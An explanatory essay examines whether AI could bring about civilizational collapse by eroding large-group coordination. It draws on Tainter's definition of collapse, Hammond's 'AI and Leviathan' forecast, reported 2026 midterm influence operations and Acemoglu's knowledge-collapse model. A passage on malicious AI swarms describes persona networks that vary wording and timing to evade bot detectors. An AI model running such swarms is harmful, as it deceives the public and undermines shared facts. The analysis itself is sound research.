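# Could AI cause civilizational collapse by weakening collective coordination?

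## What collapse and coordination mean

Civilizational collapse is the breakdown of the institutions, trade and specialised work that make up complex societies, across most of the world and for generations. Archaeologists and historians have long studied the collapse of particular societies. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that AI may cause a much larger collapse by making it harder for large groups to act together while giving individuals and small groups powers that only states used to have. Other writers fear the reverse, that AI will concentrate power in very few hands.

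How worrying either prospect is depends a good deal on what counts as a collapse. People use the word for the failure of a bank or a government, the fall of the Roman Empire, and human extinction. So evidence that AI could bring down a bank is poor evidence that it could do the same to a civilization.

### Tainter's definition

Much of the later literature starts from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), a survey of fallen societies from ancient Mesopotamia to twentieth-century Uganda. By Tainter's definition, collapse is the "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity".

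Complexity here means the number of specialised roles, levels of authority and organised controls in a society. Hunter-gatherer societies have at most a few dozen distinct social roles, according to figures Tainter cites, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. Tainter treats inequality as one dimension of complexity, so a very complex society can still be a bad place to live.

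A level of complexity is established if the society has held it, or been growing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Charlemagne's empire did not meet this condition, so Tainter classes its break-up as a failed attempt to build an empire. "Rapid" means within a few decades. John Michael Greer objects in the essay *How Civilizations Fall* that many of Tainter's examples took centuries, and the dates seem to support him.

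"Significant" is the vaguest of the four terms. Tainter gives no threshold for it, only a list of typical signs: fewer specialised occupations, weaker central control, less trade, less information passing between a centre and its outlying regions, and a smaller territory under one government. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) notes that Tainter gives examples of a "level" of complexity but never explains what one is. Whether a loss is large enough to count as significant is therefore a matter of judgement.

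Tainter's list of signs also includes less overall coordination. That could cause trouble for the argument about AI, because anyone who counts lost coordination as part of collapse can't also offer it as the cause without going in a circle. The circle disappears if one separates an ability from the things people build with it. Coordination is something people are able to do. Complexity consists of the offices, trades and controls that they set up and maintain by doing it, and these might stand for years after the ability had begun to weaken. (Tainter's own explanation of collapse, that added complexity brings shrinking returns, is a further claim, and one can accept the definition without it.)

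### Rival definitions

Tainter's definition includes some changes that most people would welcome. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo give the example of the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century. Tainter partly anticipates this point, as he distinguishes the Spanish, French and British empires from most of his cases because the governments at home survived.

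Byzantium is a harder case for Tainter. The empire slashed the size of its government in the seventh century, and he later credited this simplification with rejuvenating it. Steel and colleagues argue that if a society can save itself by becoming simpler, collapse can't be a loss of complexity. They instead say that a system collapses when it loses so much of its collective capacity, meaning its material and organisational ability to provide services, that most of the people in it go without its basic functions and the loss is hard to reverse. For a society, those functions include food, shelter and security. The definition excludes temporary disruptions such as a three-day power cut after a storm.

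A third approach defines collapse as several failures happening together. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues on the worst outcomes of climate change, defines societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a fast and lasting loss of capital and of the system's identity. Kemp's later book *Goliath's Curse* has a similar definition. As summarised in *Collapse the comforting and the scary*, a blog post about the book, governments, economies and populations can each collapse separately, and a societal collapse is when all of them collapse together.

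Tainter's definition is more convenient for a question about coordination because it is about organisation. The test that Steel and colleagues propose better explains why collapse matters. The two differ mainly when a society gets simpler without getting worse at feeding and protecting people, and a prediction of "collapse" would then be much less alarming than it sounds.

Some scholars doubt that the word "collapse" is useful at all. Specialists on the Classic Maya, for instance, still disagree over whether the society collapsed around 900 CE or only its class of warring kings did.

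### What collapse is not

Losses slower or shallower than Tainter's definition requires count as decline. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires gradually lost power and territory to competitors, and the people in the lost provinces mostly came under new rulers. Tainter concludes that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum, where no neighbour is strong enough to take over. If a neighbour is strong enough, the regime changes but the administration survives.

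An institution fails when it stops doing its job, as when a court no longer hears cases. Such failures can be dreadful but short. Tainter quotes an eyewitness who reached Istanbul in 1918, after the civil authorities had abandoned their duties for about three weeks. Trams littered the roads, the drains had stopped working, much of the police force had turned to banditry and corpses lay at street corners, but the city recovered.

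State failure is a larger breakdown, in which a government loses control of its territory, borders and internal order, or can no longer provide services. Steel and colleagues argue that even this does not necessarily mean a society has collapsed, because local governments, companies, charities and mutual aid networks may still meet people's needs.

Mass death is also distinct from collapse. *Climate Endgame* defines "global catastrophic risk" as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption to critical systems such as food, and treats human extinction separately. A collapse today would probably kill enormous numbers of people, since most people in industrial countries cannot produce their own food. Those deaths would be a consequence of the collapse, though, and a society can suffer deaths on that scale without collapsing.

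### Four cases

In December 1991 the Soviet Union, a state of some 290 million people, dissolved into fifteen states. It had existed for almost seventy years and broke up within months, so the loss was rapid and the level established. Roman's survey of explanations for collapse, *Theories and Models* (2023), counts it as a recent example. But the successor governments took over the ministries, courts and armies, and the railways, power stations and schools kept running through a deep depression. Industrial society survived the collapse of the state, so the disappearance of a government, even a very powerful one, does not by itself show that a society has collapsed.

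The western Roman Empire separated permanently from the eastern half in 395, and its last emperor lost the throne in 476. The 81 years between those dates are already more than "a few decades". The depth of the loss is easier to establish than its speed. According to an account Tainter quotes, the villas and most of the Roman towns in Britain had been burnt, looted or abandoned by 500. *The people's history of collapse*, an essay on Kemp's book, adds that regions that had specialised in producing for a large market had to reorganise what they made and how, although the end of an empire could also free some of the poor from slavery. Even this collapse, the best known in history, covered only one region of the world. The eastern empire lasted until 1453, and Persia, India and China carried on.

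The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Kingdoms, town governments and the Church survived it. In 1351 England's Parliament passed a law to hold down wages, which had risen because so many workers were dead, and royal justices enforced it. A society that can pass and enforce such a law has kept most of its complexity. Some definitions of collapse, however, count population loss by itself. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines collapse as a drastic fall in either population or complexity, so a plague this severe would qualify if it struck essentially the whole world for long enough.

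Rebels drove out Somalia's President Siad Barre in January 1991, and for years afterwards no government ruled the whole country. This was state failure by any definition, but it is less clear that it was a collapse in Tainter's sense, because the independent Somali state was only thirty years old and barely counts as "established". The case also fits poorly with Tainter's 1988 prediction that no nation could any longer collapse alone, because a neighbour would absorb it or a foreign power or lender would prop it up. No neighbour absorbed Somalia, outside help did not restore its government, and the failure did not spread through the world economy.

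These cases give "civilizational" a fairly demanding meaning. The collapse has to reach most of the world's connected societies, which Rome's did not. It also has to remove a large part of the specialised roles and organised controls within those societies, whereas the Soviet break-up mostly passed them to new owners. Tainter similarly says that particular states can rise and fall within a civilization, which ends only when its underlying complexity disappears.

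The loss also has to last for generations, long enough that the people who knew how to run the old systems have died and recovery means rebuilding those systems. A collapse that people reversed after two centuries would still be civilizational, though it would not be the unrecoverable collapse that the philosopher Toby Ord counts as one kind of existential catastrophe.

### Coordination and cooperation

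Coordination is the ability of many people to form matching expectations and act on a common plan. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Suppose two approaching drivers each score 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. Both keeping left and both keeping right are stable outcomes, because neither driver gains by switching alone. Neither has to make a sacrifice, but each has to predict what the other will do.

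Cooperation here means acting against one's own narrow interest for a common benefit. Paying tax is an example. Suppose *n* people each owe 1 unit, and the government turns every unit it receives into public services worth *m*, spread evenly over everyone. If they all pay, each ends up better off by *m* − 1. But each person gets back only *m*/*n* in services from their own unit, so someone who evades the tax gains 1 − *m*/*n*. With a million taxpayers and *m* = 3, that is almost the whole unit. Whenever *m* is between 1 and *n*, everyone is better off if all pay than if none do, but each person can gain by not paying.

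In practice the two problems overlap. Governments punish tax evasion to make paying the sensible choice. But if a tax office can pursue only 10,000 evaders a year, evasion is very risky when 10,000 people try it and fairly safe when a million do. Whether it makes sense to pay then depends partly on what people expect others to do, as does the choice of which side of the road to drive on.

### What large groups need in order to coordinate

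A few friends can settle a plan by talking until everyone agrees, but millions of people can't, so they need substitutes for that conversation. Sweden used most of these substitutes when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early on 3 September 1967.

Drivers first needed *shared facts*: the date, the hour and the new rule. They also needed *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A manager who writes privately to each of fifty employees gives them all the same information, but none of them can tell what the others have heard. Announcing it to all fifty together lets each of them see that the others have heard it too. A Swedish driver who knew about the change but suspected that oncoming drivers did not would have had good reason not to drive.

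*Credible commitments* are promises that people expect the promiser to keep, usually because the promiser would lose something by breaking them. Sweden had rebuilt junctions and altered its buses before the switch, so people had little reason to expect the government to back out. *Monitoring* means that somebody can see who is following the plan. This is easy on a road, where everyone can see a car on the wrong side, but detecting tax evasion requires records and people to check them.

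Finally, when several plans would work, a group needs some *recognised authority* to pick one. More than four in five Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right in a 1955 referendum, but parliament adopted it anyway in 1963. When the change took effect, even a driver who had voted against it was safest on the right, because everyone else would be driving there.

Governments do much of this work at the scale of a country. Administrative capacity is a government's ability to collect revenue, process cases and carry out its decisions. Drawing on the political scientists Berwick and Christia, Steel and colleagues divide the broader concept of state capacity into extracting resources, organising collective action and securing compliance. They stress that a shortage of one tends to weaken the others.

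Legitimacy is people's belief that the authority governing them has a right to their obedience. Rulers who lack it have to rely on force, and Tainter points out that coercion then uses up much of what they gain by ruling.

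## The argument in five premises

The fullest case that AI could undermine this kind of government is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-part essay by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. (A Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book, is a state strong enough to keep the peace.) Hammond supports the development of AI and says the essay is not an argument for pausing it. He argues that today's institutions developed around older technology, and worries that AI will change what individuals can do much faster than governments can reform themselves.

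### The X-ray glasses

Hammond opens with a thought experiment in which everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Some uses would be wonderful. For example, a wearer might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid and catch a cancer early. But people design homes, clothes and locker rooms on the assumption that nobody can see through them, and that assumption would become false overnight.

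Hammond describes three possible responses. People could change their norms and get used to nudity and a lack of privacy. They could adapt by putting lead in their walls and underwear. Or the government could ban or tightly regulate the glasses, which would take inspectors with the power to check everyone's eyewear. In *The Narrow Path*, a later podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he says society would probably mix all three.

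He doesn't think everyone could just agree not to buy the glasses, for the same reason that people evade taxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that owning a pair makes a person better off by 1, and living among other people who own them makes each person worse off by 3. Each person gains 1 by buying a pair, whatever the others do. So everyone buys a pair and ends up at −2, when they would all have stayed at 0 if nobody had.

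Hammond calls the glasses barely a metaphor for AI, which can already work out how people are standing in a room from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. But the thought experiment is a bit slanted, because the glasses arrive overnight and only help people who want to look. AI has spread over several years and also helps defenders, and Hammond himself writes that speeding up defensive AI may be the best hope. The story gives good reason to doubt voluntary restraint, but little idea of how hard adapting would be.

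The argument also does not depend on many people misusing AI. Hammond expects dangerous misuse to be rare. But 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, and air passengers have queued for body searches ever since. Hammond argues that if AI creates similar risks in parks and shops, more shared places may end up operating like airports.

### Why states exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when a manager could in principle hire a contractor for every task. His answer was transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them, monitoring their work and enforcing the agreement. High transaction costs make it cheaper to employ people and tell them what to do. If those costs fall, firms can buy more from outside.

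Hammond applies this theory to governments. The neighbours of a factory could in principle own rights to the air and charge the factory for polluting it. But bargaining among thousands of neighbours would be impractical, so it's easier for a government to tax the pollution. On this view, the best size for a government depends partly on transaction costs, so a technology that changes those costs will change how much government people need.

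It isn't clear whether AI will shrink or expand the role of government. If AI agents can easily find partners, negotiate and check compliance, people may buy privately what they used to need a government for. Hammond's example is ride-hailing, where private platforms with their own ratings and rules took over from a public commission. He reports that taxis' share of trips in markets like New York City fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. But governments are also easier to run when monitoring takes less effort. Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor.

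Lower transaction costs shrink the state only if they help outsiders more than they help officials. Hammond gives two reasons to expect this in liberal democracies. First, constitutions restrain governments more than they restrain companies. A suspect in the United States can refuse to testify against themselves, for example, whereas an employer with a reliable AI lie detector could quietly run it on a recording of a meeting. Second, companies adopt AI faster than public agencies do. The first reason seems weaker because it relies on legal limits, and a government can often buy or demand data that a company has collected.

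The taxi example also shows a gap in the argument. Passengers and drivers found each other more easily after the public commission lost control, so their ability to coordinate improved. A shrinking government is a step towards collapse only if it shrinks because people have become worse at acting together, not because they no longer need its help to do so.

### The forecast

In the last part of the essay, from September 2023, Hammond describes what he expects if the US government changes little or not at all, and calls it "informed speculation". He assumes that the most powerful AI systems remain controllable, so the sequence doesn't depend on AI turning against its users.

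- 2024–27: Most of the content on the internet becomes synthetic and the public loses its shared narratives. Cyberattacks spread, and countries rush to nationalise their computing and telecommunications.
- 2028–31: By 2029 it is possible to build AI that matches people on most tasks. Office workers lose their jobs in growing numbers. AI lobbyists flood Congress with messages, and hasty proposals go nowhere.
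- 2032–35: Regulators can no longer keep track of the economy, and requests swamp some agencies. Tax revenue falls, because income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which pushes disputes into private arbitration.
- 2036–39: Capable robots spread. Families leave state schools, neighbourhoods set up their own surveillance networks, and the federal government hands more and more of its functions to private providers.
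- From 2040: Many cities become company towns with checkpoints at their limits. Countries divide into police states and monarchies, failed states, and open societies that run their public services with AI, on the model of Estonia.

Most of the damage to the state happens between 2032 and 2035, when its workload rises as its income falls. Each problem makes the other worse. If tax returns get more complicated and the tax office can afford fewer auditors, it checks a smaller share of returns, which makes evasion safer and reduces revenue further.

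None of this requires anyone to attack the government. In *The Narrow Path*, Samuel Hammond stresses the danger from "valid use of unprecedented scale". He warns that if everyone had an AI lawyer, they could all sue each other constantly. He was still making this argument in February 2026, on the podcast of the research organisation Forethought. Some of the strain may have already begun. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan (2026) list 84 possible cases so far, though they expect governments to be able to stop most such surges.

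*AI as Social Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, says sweeping predictions about AI and society are more likely to mislead clever people than to guide public action. That seems right about the dates in Hammond's forecast. A timetable with this many events will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and Hammond offers it only for planning. The mechanisms are more useful because one can check them separately, for example by looking at whether AI-written claims slow down a court or whether audit rates fall.

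### The narrow corridor

Hammond takes his account of what a free society needs from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly in balance. On a graph with the power of society along the bottom and the power of the state up the side, free countries lie in a narrow band around the diagonal. Above the band is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that nobody can restrain. Below it is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or provide basic services.

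Hammond compares Switzerland and Afghanistan, which both have mountains and strong local loyalties. The Swiss cantons have a lot of autonomy within a working state, whereas Afghanistan's state was too weak to keep order, which gave the Taliban an opening to provide it.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) explains why the corridor is narrow. The state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a country stays in it only if each keeps up with the other. The right balance also differs between countries, which makes institutions hard to copy. New technology can also upset a balance that took generations to reach.

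They then ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect this balance. They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. If the state gains more from AGI, it could become despotic. Officials could watch everyone in real time and punish every minor offence. The paper's example is Tesla's 2022 recall of driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. Lawmakers wrote many rules expecting some leniency, so enforcing them perfectly would be oppressive. Automated agencies could also leave decisions to very few people.

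The absent state arises if individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do. They could use it to build financial structures and false identities that officials can't see through. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might make even honest activity impossible to follow. The government would then lose its capacity to govern and its legitimacy, and insurgents and other malicious groups would find it easier to organise.

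On the graph, AGI moves a country up and to the right at the same time. We therefore can't predict where the country will end up just from how powerful AI becomes. That depends on which side gains faster, and the same technology could produce either failure.

One failure might also lead to the other. Hammond expects governments to be tempted to clamp down once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to a later list of Hammond's claims, goes further and argues that if everyone had similarly powerful AI, the best possible outcome would be universal surveillance and social control. That would be a terrible way to live, but it would not be a collapse, because a surveillance state has plenty of officials and controls. The argument for collapse requires the state to become weak and stay weak.

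Others doubt that liberal institutions depend so heavily on the technology of their time. Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a discussion of a 2026 paper, reviews the standard arguments for markets and democracy and concludes that most of them would still hold if AI transformed the economy. This is a reason to think such institutions would still be worth having, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could get through the transition.

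### The five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument as a list. One can reconstruct it as follows:

1. AI weakens coordination in large groups.
2. AI strengthens small actors (individuals and small groups without the staff, money or authority of a state or large organisation) more than it strengthens the institutions that restrain them.
3. These changes push complexity, administrative capacity or legitimacy past a breaking point.
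4. The breakdown outruns people's attempts to adapt.
5. Local breakdowns spread to most of the world's connected societies and last for generations.

The conclusion is that AI causes civilizational collapse by weakening collective coordination.

Hammond's description of the loss of shared narratives supports premise 1. His use of Coase fits the premise less well, because lower transaction costs ought to help people coordinate. Bullock and colleagues themselves say that AI agents could gather information, negotiate and enforce agreements that are too costly to reach today. AI may help small groups coordinate more than it helps large ones, but that would make large groups weaker only by comparison. Premise 1 requires large groups to become worse at acting together than they are now.

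Writers disagree most openly about premise 2. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. *All Watched Over* (2026) warns instead that power will become concentrated by default because the best AI needs ever larger data centres.

The case for premise 4 is about speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly accelerates technological progress, the world will have to handle many serious challenges in quick succession. Agencies also can't always reform themselves. Hammond gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration. Its officials may well see what AI could do for drug testing, but its procedures are set by law, so how fast the agency can adapt depends on how fast Congress can legislate.

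Premise 5 gets the least attention. Hammond describes many countries failing at around the same time, but says little about how a failure in one would bring down another.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If large groups could coordinate as well as ever, they could organise against dangerous individuals, and any collapse that still happened would have some other cause. If institutions gained as much from AI as small actors did, they could use better monitoring and enforcement to make up for weaker voluntary cooperation. If the strain stopped short of the breaking point, the result would be slow courts and poor services rather than collapse. If people adapted in time, a breakdown might be over in weeks, like the lapse of civil authority in Istanbul in 1918 that Tainter describes. And if the breakdown did not spread worldwide, the result could be another Somalia, where the state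 failed for years while the rest of the world carried on.

(AI could also cause a collapse in other ways. A small group might use it to engineer a pandemic that wrecked a well-coordinated civilization. That is a serious possibility, but it's a different argument, and it doesn't need premise 1.)

### How moderate doubts multiply

Because the conclusion needs every premise, its probability along this route is the product of five numbers:

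P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

Suppose someone gives each premise a probability of 0.7, assuming the ones before it are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. These figures are only illustrative, but a person can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. At 0.9 for each premise the result is 0.59, and at 0.5 it is 0.03. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, the five probabilities would have to average more than about 0.87.

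Each figure is conditional on the earlier premises. Someone might put the chance that breakdown outruns adaptation at 0.4 in general, but at 0.7 in a world where large groups have already become much worse at acting together, because adapting also takes coordination. Multiplying the general figures would make the argument look weaker than it is, as would splitting it into ten steps and lowering each figure slightly out of caution.

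One very doubtful premise lowers the product more than mild doubts about several. With four premises at 0.9 and the fifth at 0.1, the product is about 0.07. Even 0.17 is hardly reassuring, however, because it would mean roughly a one in six chance of losing most of the world's complex societies for generations.

### Enclaves and rising wealth

Hammond's default outcome may not be a collapse. In his forecast, the economy is growing by more than 5% a year by the late 2030s, and after 2040 energy is cheap and almost everything except land and capital is becoming abundant. But militias threaten people in the countryside, few people travel outside the secure zones without private guards, and only an "archipelago of micro-jurisdictions" keeps the United States from being a failed state.

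This world shows several of Tainter's signs of collapse. Central control is weaker, governments rule smaller territories, and supply chains have become local again, so there is presumably less trade. Specialised mental work also matters less, because AI does so much of it.

However, much of the organisation passes to others instead of disappearing, as it did when the Soviet Union broke up. AI arbitrators replace courts, and insurers and online platforms replace safety inspectors. *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), a later essay from the same think tank, presents a version of this as attractive because AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new forms of civilization possible. Hammond also expects strong states to conquer their failed neighbours. By Tainter's account, such a conquest is a change of regime rather than a collapse, which requires a power vacuum.

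Steel and colleagues would ask whether most people still had food, shelter and security. Residents of a rich enclave would have all three, but people outside its checkpoints might not. Whether Hammond's forecast describes a collapse depends mostly on how many people would live on each side and how many countries would become failed states, and he estimates neither.

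## Does AI weaken coordination in large groups?

AI could make large groups worse at acting together, as premise 1 requires, by making the information people share less reliable, reducing what they add to shared knowledge, or weakening the institutions that organise them. It could also make agreement easier, and some experimental evidence suggests it does.

### Shared facts

The worry about shared facts arises because AI has made convincing videos, news stories and personal testimony very easy to produce, while checking them often still requires a person to call people and look for the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 genuine recordings of politicians are circulating, along with 10 fakes that viewers can't distinguish from them. Someone who believes a recording picked at random will be right 91% of the time. If the number of fakes rises to 900, they will be right 10% of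 the time. Genuine recordings will then have lost most of their value as evidence, even if nobody has believed a fake.

Common knowledge, which requires people to know what others know, is easier to damage than individual knowledge. A voter who spends an hour confirming that a recording is genuine doesn't know whether other voters have done the same, and so can't count on them to act on it. AI also makes it easy to send each audience its own version of events, so readers can't tell what others have heard.

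However, people rarely check claims themselves. They rely on newspapers, courts and election offices to check once for everybody. If a check costs $1,000 and a million people trust the newspaper that does it, the cost is a tenth of a cent per person. A flood of fakes might even make people rely on these institutions more. So the damage depends on whether people still trust the same checkers and whether false stories can get past them.

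In 2026, two influence campaigns gained credibility from news outlets and AI tools that people use to check information. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. The operatives used ChatGPT to write the stories and invent seven reporters as their authors, and legitimate outlets published some of the stories before OpenAI stopped the operation. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the false claims.

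Chatbots did better on routine questions. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that their answers about who could vote, and when, where and how, were mostly about 92 to 95% accurate, though less accurate in Spanish. Tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, where Ahmed works, found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

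Few people seem to have depended on these answers. Only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But more people encountered AI without seeking it out. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary.

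### What researchers measured in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. By October 2026 it had counted 220 such ads in the midterms, with more than $137 million spent on them, and it called that figure almost certainly too low. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a later total of $187 million and reports that Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads. One ad showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards with slogans such as "Celebrate 9/11". Many of the ads did not disclose that AI had made them, which Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute to a patchwork of state laws.

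Republicans nevertheless had heavy losses. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country and won. These results are good evidence that AI ads don't guarantee victory, but the ads may still have had some effect. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and an election has no control group to test this.

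Research on earlier campaigns also found little effect. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. A classified US assessment found no evidence that foreign meddling in the 2024 election succeeded, though Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*).

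But votes are only an indirect test of premise 1. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. Researchers at Clemson University measured this by following fabricated stories about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) similarly thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. If enough people doubt that the votes were counted honestly, a country may find it harder to act on the result, even if nobody has changed their vote.

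A better test is therefore how people behaved after the count. *After the Vote*, a review by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful online content, found that the results raised tensions within political communities but did not spur disruptive activity. That counts against the idea that AI has already destroyed the shared facts an election needs. But this was only one election, and a close result would have been a harder test.

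### Swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that past influence campaigns are a poor guide to future ones. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that work together while posing as independent people, each with its own persona. The Russian campaign of 2016 relied on human staff, who wrote blunt messages and were slow to learn which ones worked. A swarm could run thousands of personas at once, continually test new versions of a message, and map a social network to find communities worth joining. Its accounts could stay in a community long enough to become part of it, and vary their wording and timing to evade detectors that look for similar behaviour across accounts.

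The most direct threat to coordination is false consensus. People are often influenced by what others around them seem to think. If a few hundred fake neighbours all say they doubt the election office, real neighbours may come to doubt it too.

Schroeder and colleagues also worry about independence. The average of many people's guesses often beats an expert, because their separate errors cancel out. If their errors are correlated, less of this cancelling happens. A standard statistical formula shows how much accuracy a group loses. When *n* equally good judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined guess is only as accurate as that of

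*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With 1,000 people and a correlation of just 0.1, the answer is about 10. A swarm could therefore make a large public much worse at judging things without convincing most of its members of anything in particular. It would be enough for them all to listen to the same fake voices.

Suspicion can also do damage. Schroeder and colleagues expect that once people realise how many accounts may be run by machines, some will retreat into closed groups and others will accuse genuine users of being bots. Some people who run manipulation campaigns may want to be exposed, because news of a campaign also spreads doubt.

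This argument is about what swarms could do, and nobody has yet measured a swarm's effect on a real public. Its best support comes from laboratory studies in which conversations with language models shifted deeply held beliefs. The paper acknowledges that field experiments on online manipulation have found modest effects, if any, and that a swarm needs measurable feedback to improve. Likes and replies are easy to count but only roughly indicate whether anyone has changed their mind. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts, so platforms can catch at least some very large operations. The number of accounts in a network reflects how much someone tried to influence people but doesn't measure how much they succeeded.

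### The knowledge-collapse model

A public that can tell real people from fake ones still needs to know enough to make good plans. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI that is helpful and accurate could erode that knowledge.

In the model, each decision needs both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and also needs to know about the particular patient. Effort spent on learning produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. But the doctor's reward comes only from treating the patient better, because one doctor's addition to medical knowledge is too small to make a difference to that doctor.

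AI agents then begin advising doctors on specific cases. The better the advice, the less a doctor gains by working the case out themselves, so doctors make less effort and add less to general knowledge. Each doctor's choice is sensible, but together these choices leave later doctors with less general knowledge to draw on.

Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the general facts. Let *e* be each person's effort, *I* the number of people who pool what they learn, λ the amount that a unit of effort adds, and Σ² the speed at which the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. The stock in the next period is

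*X*′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*))

Effort raises the stock and change wears it down. If everyone stopped learning, *X* would shrink towards zero.

The result depends largely on three assumptions: specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, people can't learn about their own case without also adding to general knowledge, and AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge. Extensions of the model relax the last two.

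Whether the stock can collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, called the elasticity of effort. The critical elasticity is 4, at which cutting the reward by a tenth cuts effort by about a third, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

The number comes from how effort scales when the stock of knowledge is already very small. The effort needed to maintain the stock is then proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people make falls only to a half, so knowledge tends to recover. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth and knowledge shrinks further.

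Above 4, a society can fall into a trap in which its general knowledge declines to zero unless it starts with enough to settle at a high level. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid the trap. Past a certain accuracy, the high level disappears, and general knowledge falls to zero wherever it started. Below 4 there is no such trap, but general knowledge still falls as AI improves. In both cases, sufficiently accurate AI makes people worse off in the long run, even though each improvement helps them at first.

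Acemoglu and colleagues suggest two remedies. A regulator could add noise to AI advice so that people keep learning, or people could get better at pooling what they know. Pooling always helps in the model, but its returns diminish quickly. The AI accuracy that a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of *I*.

### Has the elasticity been measured?

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical" and do not estimate the elasticity. This is the central complaint of Kallel and El Louadi (2026) in their July critique, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They expect the elasticity to vary a lot, because doctors and lawyers have licences, legal liability and reputations that keep them learning, whereas someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop learning as soon as AI can fix it. An elasticity above 4 would be very high. Most economists' estimates of how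 much working hours respond to pay are below 1, although learning is probably easier to skip than work.

Measuring this elasticity will be difficult. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times, to see how much less their members contribute in public. But they define elasticity as how strongly effort responds to AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward. They acknowledge that their method would not by itself recover the number in the original model, so even a good study of this kind might not show whether a profession is above or below 4.

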